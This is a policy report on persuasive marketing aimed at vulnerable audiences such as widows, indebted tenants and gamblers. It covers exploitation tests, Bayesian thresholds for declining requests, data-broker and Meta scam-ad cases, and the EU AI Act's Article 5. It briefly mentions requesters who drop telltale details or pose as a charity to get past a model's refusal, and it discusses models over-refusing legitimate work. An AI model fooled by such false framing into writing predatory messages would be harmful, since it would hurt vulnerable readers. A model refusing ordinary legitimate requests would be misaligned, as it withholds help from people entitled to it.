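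The difficulty is timing, because in the month after the funeral she may be grateful, exhausted and unable to think about her own death in any settled way. If the hospice also provides her bereavement counselling, she may feel that refusing would be ungrateful or even risky. Goodin's account explains this problem well because she depends on the hospice for something she needs. The hospice could avoid most of the problem by keeping appeals out of its counselling letters and waiting some months before raising the subject. A charity that found her through an obituary would have no such relationship to explain its letter, and would do worse on disclosure.

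Appeals for good causes can wear people down as effectively as those for bad ones. After Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old poppy seller from Bristol, died in 2015, Britain's Fundraising Standards Board found that 99 charities had held her details and estimated that she had received as many as 466 charity mailings in a single year. Each letter might have passed all four tests on its own.

### Bankruptcy lawyers

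Like the lender, lawyers who write to people facing foreclosure find their readers in court records, write when those readers are frightened and charge for the service. In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not ban truthful letters of this kind outright, reasoning that people can put a letter in a drawer or throw it away. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), it let Florida make lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims and their families. In this report's terms, the first ruling relied on the ease of exit, and the second allowed for readers who need time before they can exit.

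The readers may have a lot to gain from bankruptcy protection. *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes* (Dobbie and Song, 2015) compared Americans whose bankruptcy cases happened to go to lenient judges with those whose cases went to strict ones. Protection under Chapter 13, which lets people keep their property while they follow a repayment plan, cut the five-year foreclosure rate by 19 percentage points and raised earnings. The study covered only people who had already filed, so it does not show that everyone who gets a lawyer's letter should file for bankruptcy.

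The lawyer's interests can still differ from the client's. Foohey, Lawless and their co-authors found in *"No Money Down" Bankruptcy* (2017) that some people file under Chapter 13 mainly because it lets them pay the lawyer in instalments, although Chapter 7 is usually cheaper and quicker. A letter that advertises "no money down" to someone with no cash appeals to the same weakness as the lender's monthly payment. A letter that explains both options and what each costs would count as considerate adaptation.

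### Advertising treatment to gamblers

A clinic that treats gambling addiction wants to reach the same people as a bookmaker, perhaps at the same moment. Someone who has just lost £200 may be more willing to ask for help that evening than at any other time. An advertisement timed for that evening uses their distress to lower their resistance to treatment, but they may well want treatment when they are calm.

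The details of the advertisement still matter, because pictures of a roulette wheel or a club's colours could act as cues to bet. Treatment is also a business in many countries, and some operators have abused it. In 2017 Google restricted advertising on searches for addiction treatment in the United States after reports of misleading marketing by rehabilitation centres. If a clinic earns more by filling beds than by helping patients, its request for an advertisement deserves the same questions as the lender's.

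### Where the tests conflict

Treatment for gamblers also shows that an easy exit can be the wrong thing to offer. GAMSTOP, a free British scheme, lets people block their own access to gambling websites for at least six months, and they cannot cancel early. A message promoting it to a vulnerable gambler therefore fails the exit test as written. But his considered standards should prevail here, because he signs up expecting to want to withdraw, and the scheme would be useless to him if he could. The same argument would not justify a lender locking borrowers in, because they have not asked for protection from their own later choices.

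Disclosure can conflict with kindness. The FCA advises firms not to use the word "vulnerable" with customers, since many dislike it. A bank that notices repeated payments to the same charity may suspect that a customer's memory is failing, but a letter saying so would be cruel and might be mistaken. The bank can instead send her a simple statement of her recent payments and offer to talk. If she later learned the reason for the letter and was embarrassed, that would not show that the bank had exploited her. The disclosure test works better when narrowed to whether she would think the sender had used the information against her.

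The understanding and gain tests conflict when a misleading message would do people good. A charity might get more tenants to call by implying that bailiffs were already on their way, and some of those tenants would keep their homes as a result. A writer who looked only at the gain would approve the message, but the tenants would have decided based on false information, and some would panic or stop trusting the charity. No formula exists for weighing the two tests against each other, but it is at least reasonable to be strict about false statements, since a truthful version of the same appeal is nearly always available.

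Requesters also tend to be too optimistic about what their readers would want on reflection. A gambling company can always say that its customers enjoy betting. The gain test is less reliable when the person applying it profits from a favourable answer. The other three tests then become more useful, because they depend on features of the message that an outsider can check.

### Is it patronising to call people vulnerable?

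In 1990, R.J. Reynolds planned to launch Uptown, a menthol cigarette aimed at Black smokers, in Philadelphia, but dropped the plan after Black clergy and health groups campaigned against it. Benjamin Hooks, who led the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that had accepted money from tobacco companies, objected that criticising such targeting implied that Black people could not make their own choices. Marketers often make the same complaint about protecting vulnerable audiences, and *Drawing the line between targeting and patronizing* examines whether it is justified.

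This worry is a serious one when protection works by keeping offers away from people. Rogers and colleagues share it, and recommend responses that build people's resilience and their ability to run their own lives. If almost half of British adults have a characteristic of vulnerability, a rule against selling to such people would exclude them all.

Many vulnerable people already get too few offers of financial products. In the FCA's research, only 33 percent of people with low capability said it was easy to find suitable financial products, compared with 75 percent of people who were not in vulnerable circumstances. The FCA's earlier guidance cites research in which only one in three people with severe mental health problems had home insurance or a savings account. An AI model that refused to write insurance advertisements for people with depression would make this worse.

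Some philosophers question whether anyone should stop even an unfair deal. If both sides gain and the stronger side had the right not to deal, making the offer seems no worse than ignoring the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the non-worseness claim and reports that most specialists doubt it. It also quotes Allen Wood's warning that a ban may consign the vulnerable person "to an even worse fate than being exploited". The tenant whose employer paid late, for example, would be worse off if nobody could lend to her.

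These arguments are strongest against a government that bans the transaction, and much weaker against a writer who declines to use a particular tactic. If a model leaves the false deadline out of a loan advertisement, the tenant can still take the loan. The non-worseness claim also assumes that both sides gain, which is doubtful when the product is predatory. Letting a person accept a bad offer because she doesn't know of a better one does not respect her choices. Telling the widow that other masons charge half as much would give her more control over the purchase.

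The four tests avoid much of the insult because a writer can apply them to a message without deciding that old people are gullible or that people in debt are foolish. Most of the resulting changes, such as stating the total price, would help any reader. Some risk of condescension remains, since a text in very simple sentences can offend a retired judge who owes rent. Some of the firms that the FCA studied dealt with this by consulting panels of people who had lived through the difficulties in question. The debt charity could do the same by showing its draft to a few former clients, who would know better than its staff or a language model whether they would have called.

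## What an audience description reveals about intent

The four tests for exploitation apply to a draft, but a model has to decide whether to help when it has only the request. Often the most useful evidence is how the requester describes the readers and explains choosing them. A lender and a debt charity may both ask for a text message to tenants who are behind on rent, but they are unlikely to give the same reason for choosing them.

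### The parts of a description

An audience description can have as many as five parts. The examples here come from an invented request to sell headstones.

| Part | Example | Who else might write it |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Recent widows | Hospices, pension offices, probate lawyers |
| Impairing state | Exhausted and new to handling money | Bereavement counsellors, banks |
| Reason for choosing them | They seldom ask a second mason for a price | A regulator warning widows about prices |
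| Instruction to press on the weakness | Make a cheaper stone feel like a betrayal | A trainer who wants an example message |
| Steps to avoid protectors | Reach her before her son visits | Very few people |

Naming a vulnerable group in a request proves little about intent, because people who help the group also have to name it. Memory clinics write to people with dementia, helplines write to gamblers, and regulators write to both. If helpers send more of these requests than predators do, a model that treated the group's name as a warning sign would mostly refuse helpers.

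A description of what impairs the audience doesn't reveal much more about intent. A nurse who wants a letter her patients can follow may describe the effects of dementia in more detail than a fraudster would.

A requester's reason for choosing the readers is more informative than a description of them because it connects their condition to what the requester wants from them. Suppose two requesters mention that their readers lose track of long letters. One asks for a short letter, and the other asks for the price to be on the last page. Both describe the same people, but only the second requester is counting on them not to finish the letter.

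An instruction to press on the weakness is stronger evidence still, though stop-smoking services also ask for letters that frighten people.

The most worrying sign is usually an attempt to avoid people or systems that protect the audience, such as relatives, bank staff and self-exclusion registers like GAMSTOP. A bookmaker that asks for help removing registered gamblers from its mailing list is respecting the register, but one that wants to reach them through a foreign website is trying to get round it. Avoidance can also be innocent. A women's refuge may want to send a woman a text that her violent husband would not recognise, though he might well describe himself as her protector.

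### How the details add up

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, how much a detail should raise suspicion depends on how much more common it is in predatory requests than in legitimate ones. A detail that appears in nearly every predatory request is almost no evidence of intent if it also appears in nearly every legitimate one.

In an invented example, a model receives 20,000 requests for messages to people in debt, and 1 in 200 is predatory. Some requesters mention that the readers need money this week. A few of them also ask for wording that will keep the readers from talking to their families.

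| Requests | Predatory | Legitimate | Chance that one is predatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Mention an urgent need for money | 60 | 3,980 | 1.5% |
| Also ask to keep families out of it | 30 | 10 | 75% |

The urgent need for money appears in 60 percent of the predatory requests and 20 percent of the legitimate ones, so it is three times as likely in a predatory request. Because legitimate requests were far more common, it raises the chance that a request is predatory to only about 1.5 percent. Among the requests that mention the urgent need, half of the predatory ones also ask to keep families out of it, compared with about a quarter of one percent of the legitimate ones. This second detail is 200 times as likely in a predatory request, and it raises the chance to about 75 percent.

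The same calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 199. Multiplying by 3 and then by 200 gives odds of 600 to 199, which is a probability of 600 out of 799, or about 75 percent.

Multiplying like this is safe only if each detail adds something new. "Behind on the rent" and "short of cash" are nearly the same fact, and a model that counted both would rate a charity's request as more suspicious just because it mentioned the same hardship twice. The figure of 200 therefore has to come from requests that already mention the urgent need.

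The starting rate also matters a lot. The same two details would raise the chance that a request is predatory to 23 percent if 1 in 2,000 requests were predatory, and to 97 percent if 1 in 20 were. The real rate probably depends on where the model is used. A model in a payday lender's marketing software is likely to receive different requests from one that a hospital provides to its staff.

### When to decline

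Whether to refuse a request depends on the probability that it is predatory and on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let p be that probability, B the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate request, and H the harm done by serving a predatory one. Writing the message does an expected harm of p × H, and refusing loses an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B. Refusing is better when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p is larger than B/(B + H).

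Suppose, in the same invented example, that a refusal costs a legitimate requester £30 of extra work and a predatory message costs its readers £570. The threshold for refusing is then a 5 percent (30/600) chance that the request is predatory. The model should write for requesters who mention an urgent need for money (1.5 percent predatory) and decline for those who also want families kept out of it (75 percent predatory). Refusing all 4,040 requests that mention the urgent need would cost legitimate requesters £119,400 and spare readers £34,200. Refusing only the 40 with both details would cost legitimate requesters £300 and spare readers £17,100.

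A model tends to treat similar requests alike, so each decision is in effect a policy, and it makes sense to weigh those requests together. Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise suggests thinking about everyone who might plausibly send the same message.

Deciding what to include in B and H is hard. If a debt charity's text would keep some tenants in their homes, B should include their benefit as well as the charity's saved time. With B at £300, the threshold rises to 34 percent. H should include only the harm that the model's help adds. A fraudster who could write an equally good message in ten minutes gains little from one text but might gain a lot from ten thousand personalised ones.

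A very large H can require the model to refuse even requests with no suspicious details. If a predatory message would do £30,000 of harm and a refusal still cost only £30, the threshold would be about 0.1 percent, and the model would have to refuse every request in the example. This result is strange, so anyone who gets it should check whether B is too low before concluding that the model should refuse all requests to write to people in debt.

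The rule also compares only two options, writing the message as requested and refusing. A model can often write a fairer version instead, as it could with the lender's text. Most legitimate requesters would lose little, and a predatory one would get a much less useful message, so this is often the best choice when the probability of predatory intent is neither very low nor very high.

### What marketing lists revealed

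Mailing-list companies have faced a similar problem for decades, because their customers also ask for a certain kind of person without fully explaining their plans. In May 2007 *The New York Times* reported that the American data company infoUSA had advertised a list called "Suffering Seniors", of 4.7 million people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease. "Elderly Opportunity Seekers" had 3.3 million older people looking for ways to make money, and "Oldies but Goodies" offered 500,000 gamblers over 55 at 8.5 cents each. One list's description called the people on it gullible, according to Chief Marketer's *InfoUSA Challenges New York Times Facts in Scam Artists Story*.

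A cancer charity could use a list of older people with cancer, but it is hard to think of an honest business that needs gullible customers. Describing the audience as gullible is therefore much stronger evidence of intent to exploit them than mentioning their diagnosis.

infoUSA denied that it had ever called anyone gullible or compiled lists with those names. It said that most of the buyers in the article had come to it through a small list broker it had acquired, which at one point served customers looking for older people interested in sweepstakes and gaming. The company said it had left that business after an investigation in Iowa.

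*A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (2013), by the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, examined nine data brokers. They sold groupings of consumers with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". Experian offered a scoring tool for finding "under-banked" people, who make little use of ordinary banks. Its marketing material said these included widows, recent immigrants and military personnel, and noted how much under-banked people spent on services such as payday loans and cheque cashing.

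The staff thought these products would appeal to sellers of high-cost loans, but did not review whether anyone had used them harmfully. A credit union with a cheap savings account might want to reach the same widows. The companies also sold lists of rich people under names such as "American Royalty", so an unflattering name may only mean that marketers had to label every income group.

Some sellers tried to control what buyers did with the data. One sample Equifax contract banned resale for payday or short-term lending. Such rules work only if they are enforced. In 2012, the FTC alleged that Equifax had improperly sold more than 17,000 lists of people who were late with their mortgage payments. The buyer resold some of the lists to firms pitching debt relief, including firms that law enforcement had already investigated.

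Epsilon, another of the nine companies, refused to tell the committee who its customers were. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* later showed that some of them were fraudsters. In a settlement in January 2021, Epsilon admitted that employees in one unit had knowingly sold lists covering more than 30 million people to fraudulent mailing schemes from 2008 to 2017. The schemes told people they had won a large prize or a personal psychic reading and only had to pay a fee. Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims.

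Epsilon built its lists by predicting who was most likely to respond to a client's mailings, and some of its data came from charities. Charities and sweepstakes fraudsters both want people who answer their mail, so a request for "likely responders" would not have shown which kind of client was asking. But the employees had better evidence, because they knew that the letters were false and that the authorities had arrested and convicted some of these clients or others like them.

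A language model usually has no information about a requester's past. The company that runs the service may be able to see that an account has asked for forty prize letters this week, so it can sometimes detect a pattern that isn't visible in any one conversation.

### What a writer should have known

American courts consider what an offender knew about the victims in sentencing. The federal sentencing guidelines add two levels to the seriousness of an offence if the offender "knew or should have known" that a victim was vulnerable, and two more if there were many such victims, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Offenses Involving Vulnerable Victims*.

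In one recent case, a fraud ring convinced older Americans that hackers had got into their bank accounts, and McKhaela McNamara collected the cash. A 70-year-old woman in rural Michigan, believing McNamara was a federal agent, handed her $398,000 over six meetings. McNamara argued on appeal that nothing showed she had targeted vulnerable people. In *United States v. McKhaela Katelynn McNamara*, Chief Judge Sutton (2025) answered that the rule "requires knowledge, not intent". McNamara had admitted knowing that the scheme defrauded elderly people, and she had watched the same woman fall for it six times.

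The court agreed with McNamara that a victim's age is not enough by itself, because the vulnerability has to be connected to the crime. Sutton contrasted her case with that of a funeral home owner and her mother, who promised to cremate people's relatives and sold their body parts instead. Another appeals court had held that those families were not necessarily vulnerable victims, because it was unclear whether their grief had made the fraud easier. The same distinction applies to requests for persuasive messages, which can mention an audience's grief without relying on it.

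The official commentary also distinguishes choosing vulnerable people from reaching them by accident. In the 2005 edition, which Justia's *Victim-Related Adjustments* (2005) reproduces, the increase applies to someone who markets a useless cancer cure, but not to someone who sells fraudulent securities by mail to the general public and happens to reach a senile buyer.

"Should have known" is a sensible standard for a model too. If a requester attaches a spreadsheet with a column of dementia diagnoses, the model should take them into account even if the instructions don't mention dementia. But a court applies this standard at sentencing, when it already knows that there was a crime and only has to decide how bad it was. A model also has to judge what the requester wants from the readers, because a debt charity knows that its readers are vulnerable too and has done nothing wrong.

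### Requests that leave out the telling details

A requester who knows that a detail will lead to a refusal can leave it out. In the invented example, half of the predatory requests that mention an urgent need for money do not ask to keep families out of it. Those 30 requests fall into a group with 3,970 legitimate ones, so 0.75 percent of the group is predatory, and the model would write all 4,000 messages. If predatory requesters learned which details to drop, nearly all of them would end up in this group. The people who still included those details would mostly be careless, inexperienced or innocent.

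Most people who ask for an advertisement don't think to explain who it's for, so a missing description isn't suspicious in itself. But a model can sometimes infer the audience from the product. For example, only people who have cancer, or love someone who does, are likely to buy a cancer cure. Sutton made a similar point about fraud, writing that the way a scam works often reveals something about how vulnerable its victims are. If someone requests a pop-up warning that tells people to withdraw their savings and give them to an agent in a car park, the model can infer that the target is vulnerable people, because hardly anyone else would obey it.

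When an audience description has little detail, the model should give more weight to what the requester is selling and on what terms. This won't catch every case, because a bookmaker can request a cheerful message about a football match and then send it to the customers who lost the most the day before.

### Advertising systems that choose the readers

Some requesters upload an advertisement without choosing an audience and let the platform's software decide who sees it. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) against Meta quotes *The New York Times* as reporting that advertisers used to ask for, say, women in New York aged 24 to 35, but Meta now uses AI to recommend which customers they should pursue.

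Software that looks for people likely to respond to an advertisement can find vulnerable people even if no one instructs it to. If the advertisement is for a fake investment, for example, the people likely to respond are those most likely to believe it.

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents (the article is reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta tries to match advertisements to a person's interests. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, and projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

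Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower because the estimate included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give an updated figure. He also said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

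The documents also show that Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95 percent certain that they were committing fraud. Meta charged suspects below that level more to advertise, which Stone said was meant to make them less competitive. Under the rule for declining requests, a 95 percent threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser (B) is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue (H). A ban is a heavier penalty than a refusal to write one text, and it could ruin a small shop that finds all its customers on Facebook. But a fraudster who keeps an account can go on taking people's savings, and it is difficult to see how the shop's loss could be 19 times as large. Charging suspects more reduces the harm somewhat, though Meta also earns more from each scam advertisement it sells.

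*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), a study by researchers outside the company, examined the advertisements that a panel of Facebook users saw. On average, 12 percent were problematic, but some people saw far more, and older users saw clickbait and scams more often. Some of these differences remained when advertisers had not targeted anyone, which implies that Facebook's own system was partly responsible. Advertisers' targeting caused other differences. For example, Black participants saw a higher share of clickbait, but only when advertisers had targeted them. The findings may not hold for Facebook users outside the panel.

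Santa Clara County sued Meta over scam advertisements in May 2026, and in October Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* alleges that Meta knowingly used its data on account holders to help advertisers reach vulnerable people. No court has yet ruled on this allegation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that one advertisement in the Rhode Island case promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions.

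A model asked for 2,000 versions of that advertisement could recognise the problem from the false promise, without an audience description. A truthful advertisement for an expensive loan is harder to judge, because the platform's software might show it mainly to people who cannot repay the loan. The model that writes the advertisement would not see a description of those people, and perhaps the lender would not either.

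### Agents that pick readers from customer data

An AI agent, which carries out tasks in several steps and can use a company's software, may both choose the readers and write to them. The requester might give only a goal, such as winning back customers who have stopped buying. The agent then searches the customer records, selects the people who seem most likely to return, and writes each of them a message.

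This could produce the same result as Epsilon's lists without a dishonest employee, because the people most likely to respond may include those who cannot stop gambling or who forget that they have already paid. The agent receives no suspicious instruction that it could notice.

But an agent that selects its own audience knows much more than a copywriter does, because it can compare the people it selected with the people it left out. Suppose a bookmaker's agent picks 5,000 former customers, and 40 percent of them had set a limit on their own deposits, compared with 5 percent of all customers. The agent has evidently found people who were trying to gamble less. It "should have known" this, even though a freelance writer with a one-line brief could not have, and it can remove those people before writing anything.

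The comparison requires the agent to look at records that may reveal addiction or illness. Customers might reasonably resent this, but the agent is already using the same records to sell to them. A bookmaker that lets an agent study customers' losses to time an offer has a weak case for forbidding it to notice which customers are in trouble.

### How well models infer intent

A model judging a request may fail to work out what the requester wants, or it may work it out and still respond badly. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested these abilities separately by first measuring whether a model could identify a prompt's general purpose, then scoring how safely it responded to the same prompt. They collected 32,000 responses from 25 groups of models. In paired comparisons, the refusal rate fell by 17.5 percentage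 points, and they conclude that a model's caution can depend on how a request is worded even when the model has recognised the intent.

Exploitative marketing requests are a concern because marketers use bland terms for almost everything. A requester can ask for "a re-engagement flow for high-response seniors with low verification behaviour". A model may be able to explain that this means old people who pay without checking, and still write the messages because the request sounds like ordinary office work.

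*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a set of test prompts that keeps the task the same and varies whether the purpose is benign, ambiguous or malicious. A good model should help fully with the benign version and limit its help with the others, but current models struggled to do this. The test closely matches the case of the lender and the charity, who want texts to the same tenants for different purposes. However, real requesters can lie. A model that believed every stated purpose might do well on prompts where the purpose is true and still help any fraudster who claimed to work for a charity or to be doing research.

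*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that safety classifiers, models that label requests as harmful or safe, do better when their training includes the intent behind each request. The classifier writes a short summary of the user's goal along with its label. For a persuasive message, a useful summary would include what the user wants the readers to do and why these readers are likely to do it. But the summaries used for training are judgements about what a user wanted, so a classifier can learn to match them even when they are wrong.

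### When a clarifying question helps

When a requester's intent is unclear, asking for more information is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the model does and honest and dishonest requesters would tend to answer differently.

Suppose a request has an 8 percent chance of being predatory, and the model declines any request above 5 percent. Asking whether the requester has good intentions won't help if 90 percent of legitimate requesters and 85 percent of predatory ones would say yes. A yes lowers the chance only to 7.6 percent, so the model would still decline.

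The model does better to ask what the loan costs in total, so that it can put the figure in the message. If 90 percent of legitimate requesters supply the figure but only 30 percent of predatory ones do, an answer lowers the chance that the requester is predatory to 2.8 percent, and the model can write the message. A refusal to answer raises the chance to 38 percent. These numbers are invented too, but the questions do differ, because anyone can claim to mean well, while a lender that relies on borrowers not knowing the total cost loses that advantage by printing it.

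Good questions to ask a requester tend to be about things that will appear in the message or limit its use, such as the price, how to cancel, or whether the mailing list leaves out people on a self-exclusion register. Most honest requesters can answer these easily, and their answers often improve the message. A requester can still invent a price, but then the message contains a specific false statement that a reader or regulator can check.

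Clarifying questions also have drawbacks. A charity worker with a court deadline that afternoon may give up, and one who has to justify every mention of debt may feel accused. If the model could write a harmless version with a blank for the total price, it can do so immediately and explain why the blank is there. In an automated system, there may be nobody to answer, so an agent that writes to thousands of customers overnight needs instructions in advance about when to leave someone out and when to wait for a person to check the list in the morning.

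## The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

AI developers can choose which persuasive messages their models refuse to write, but EU law sets a minimum. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices, and two of the bans are relevant to persuasive messages. Point (a) of Article 5(1) concerns manipulative and deceptive techniques, and point (b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both have applied since 2 February 2025.

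Two days after that date, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation of the bans in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### Four conditions and a causal link

Point (b) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

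1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The exploitation has the aim or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person in that position.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

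The Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the change in behaviour and the harm. Suppose a lender in London uses AI to sell expensive loans to tenants in Dublin who are deep in debt. The Act applies because the lender uses the AI's output in the EU. A regulator would have to show that the pitch exploited the tenants' debts, that it was likely to make some of them borrow when they otherwise wouldn't have, and that borrowing was likely to leave them seriously worse off, even if no tenant had yet been harmed.

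The ban can apply to a message that has a distorting effect, even if the lender did not intend it. It can therefore cover messages that nobody designed to exploit anyone, such as a loan advertisement that automated testing selected because it drew the most applications.

The exploitation condition is harder to meet by accident. In the Commission's view, a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them, since nobody targeted them. That changes if the provider or deployer knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, but does nothing. By the same reasoning, a lender whose testing happens to favour the text that works best on people who cannot repay might have a defence at first, but that defence would be much weaker once the lender has seen who defaults.

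Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, Denmark's digital government agency, reads the condition a little more broadly in its guide to point (b), *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udnytter særlige sårbarheder* (2025). It considers that a system can treat everyone alike and still exploit vulnerable people, for instance if its way of communicating has a strong effect on children and none on other users.

### How point (a) differs

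Point (a) covers subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. Point (b) has no such requirement, because children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make informed decisions. A regulator applying point (b) therefore has to prove only that a message exploited its readers' vulnerability and distorted what they did, not that it weakened their judgement.

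If a message could fall under either ban, the European Commission would look at what the exploitation mainly relies on. Point (a) applies if the method would work on anybody, as with images that influence what people buy but flash past too quickly to notice. Point (b) applies if the sender targets people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or socio-economic situation, as with insurance offers that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity.

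### Which of the five states count

The list of protected characteristics in point (b) is closed, so it covers some kinds of vulnerability much better than others.

| State | Covered by point (b)? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | Yes, under 18 | Age |
| Cognitive decline | Yes | Age or disability |
| Debt | Often | Socio-economic situation |
| Addiction | Uncertain | Possibly disability |
| Grief | Probably not | None |

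The ban has a sharp age cut-off for young people. A 17-year-old is in a protected group even if confident, while an anxious 19-year-old student is in one only if she qualifies on another ground.

There is no equivalent age limit for older people. The Commission recognises that they may have reduced cognitive capacity "even if not suffering from dementia". This helps because people can start to lose the ability to manage money years before a dementia diagnosis. A 50-year-old with early-onset dementia could qualify through disability, which the Commission defines to include long-term mental and intellectual impairments. In both cases, the vulnerability has to result from the person's age or disability, so selling an ordinary coat to an 80-year-old woman does not exploit her age.

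The ban covers debt only because the European Parliament got people's socio-economic situation added during negotiations. The Commission's original proposal did not mention it, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The Commission mainly has in mind fairly stable conditions, such as extreme poverty, but accepts that temporary ones, such as over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment, may count too. A tenant with five loans and an eviction notice would probably qualify, but one who is a month behind on rent because her employer paid her late might not, even though a lender could put the same pressure on her.

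The Commission excludes "situations such as grievances or loneliness that may be experienced by any person", because they are not specific from a socio-economic perspective. "Grievances" normally means complaints, but the drafters may have meant grief, since they list the word alongside loneliness. Even if they didn't, the same reasoning seems to apply, because anyone can lose someone close to them and mourning is not a social or economic position. It is therefore reasonable to infer that grief alone falls outside point (b), though the Commission hasn't said so.

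Part of this reasoning is weak, because anyone can lose a job too, and the Commission is willing to count temporary unemployment. Loneliness must then be excluded mainly because it isn't socio-economic, which is also true of grief.

Some mourners may qualify on other grounds, such as a widow who is 85 or whose husband's death left her poor. But the ban would cover a message to her on those grounds only if the sender exploited her age or poverty. The mason who writes nine days after a funeral because new widows seldom call a competitor is relying on grief, which affects a widow of 40 in much the same way.

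### Can addiction count as a disability?

The Commission discusses addiction as a harm that AI can cause, for example through games that keep children playing compulsively. It does not address whether someone who is already addicted has a disability.

Gambling disorder arguably fits the definition of disability, which covers long-term impairments that, in interaction with other barriers, hinder people from participating fully in society. The disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis, and in severe cases it can last for years and lead people to lose their jobs and families. The EU Court of Justice read a similar definition broadly in a 2014 employment case about Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder who had lost his job. The court ruled that obesity can be a disability if it limits a person over the long term, and that it doesn't matter whether the person contributed to the condition. The second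 point would counter the objection that gamblers chose to gamble.

Many people with a gambling problem keep working and hide it well, so it may be difficult to show that they cannot participate fully in society. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly excludes compulsive gambling from its definition of disability, and a court that follows the Commission's advice to interpret the bans narrowly could do something similar. There is a fairly good case for treating a severe addiction of many years as a disability, but a poor one for including a few months of excessive betting.

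A gambler may also qualify as vulnerable because gambling has damaged his finances. If he owes more than he can repay, and a bookmaker's message presents the next bet as a way out of debt, the message exploits his over-indebtedness as well as his addiction.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, Denmark's digital government agency, illustrates the ban with an invented case. A Danish gambling company buys an AI advertising system called LuckyLegacy AI, which finds people over 65 with low incomes and little understanding of technology, partly from their searches about pensions, medicine and housing benefit. The system shows them casino advertisements with soothing, nostalgic voices and promises that they can win an inheritance for their grandchildren. The agency concludes that this breaches Article 5(1)(b) because it exploits their age and finances.

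It also says that distortion is easiest to show for people who have never gambled and harder to show for those who already gamble a lot online. This is a problem because heavy gamblers are often the people such messages harm most. But an existing habit does not prove that a message had no effect. The Australian opt-out trial suggests that marketing makes even regular bettors bet more, and a regulator could use evidence of that kind to argue that messages distort the behaviour of people who already gamble.

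### What point (a) may still catch

The European Commission says that exploiting loneliness may still fall under point (a), and the same should be true of grief. Point (a) protects everyone, but to apply it a regulator has to identify a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.

A service that sent a widow messages in her dead husband's voice to make her renew a subscription would be a strong candidate for prohibition. The Commission's examples of manipulation include a system that writes highly persuasive messages based on a person's data or exploits individual vulnerabilities. Its example of deception is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative. The widow knows that her husband is dead, so the messages may not deceive her, but Article 5(1)(a) also covers manipulation that people notice and cannot resist. That coverage could also help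 a gambler who recognises that a free-bet offer is manipulative but takes it anyway.

The ban would be harder to apply to the mason's truthful letter. The closest example in the Commission's guidelines is an advertising system that secretly detects people's emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission regards this as manipulation because the system hides what it is doing and works against the buyer's interests. The mason also picks a moment of weakness and charges more, but he finds that moment from a list of deaths rather than by detecting emotions. Even if a regulator accepted the comparison, it would have to show that the letter impaired the widow's ability to make an informed decision and that overpaying for a headstone did her significant harm.

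### When a lender asks a chatbot for a pitch

Most of the Commission's examples involve AI that picks its targets or talks to them, but when someone requests a sales message, the AI only writes the text. For example, an employee of the London lender might ask a general-purpose chatbot for a text message to indebted tenants in Dublin, edit it a little and send it.

The lender is the *deployer*, the party that uses an AI system professionally. The employee is not a deployer because she acts under the company's authority. Deployers must not use AI in a prohibited way, and the Commission says this includes any misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. The lender therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the chatbot did not refuse to write the message. Claiming to be a debt charity to get past a refusal would count against the lender, because the Commission expects deployers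 not to bypass a provider's safeguards.

An individual who uses AI for purely personal purposes does not have a deployer's obligations. But the Commission does not consider crime purely personal, so a man who uses a chatbot to defraud his elderly neighbour is not exempt.

The company that developed the chatbot and put it on the market is its *provider*. If another firm builds the model into its own marketing software and sells that under its own name, that firm is the software's provider. The Commission says providers must not release systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. It expects them to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as feasible and proportionate, and to rule out prohibited uses in their terms.

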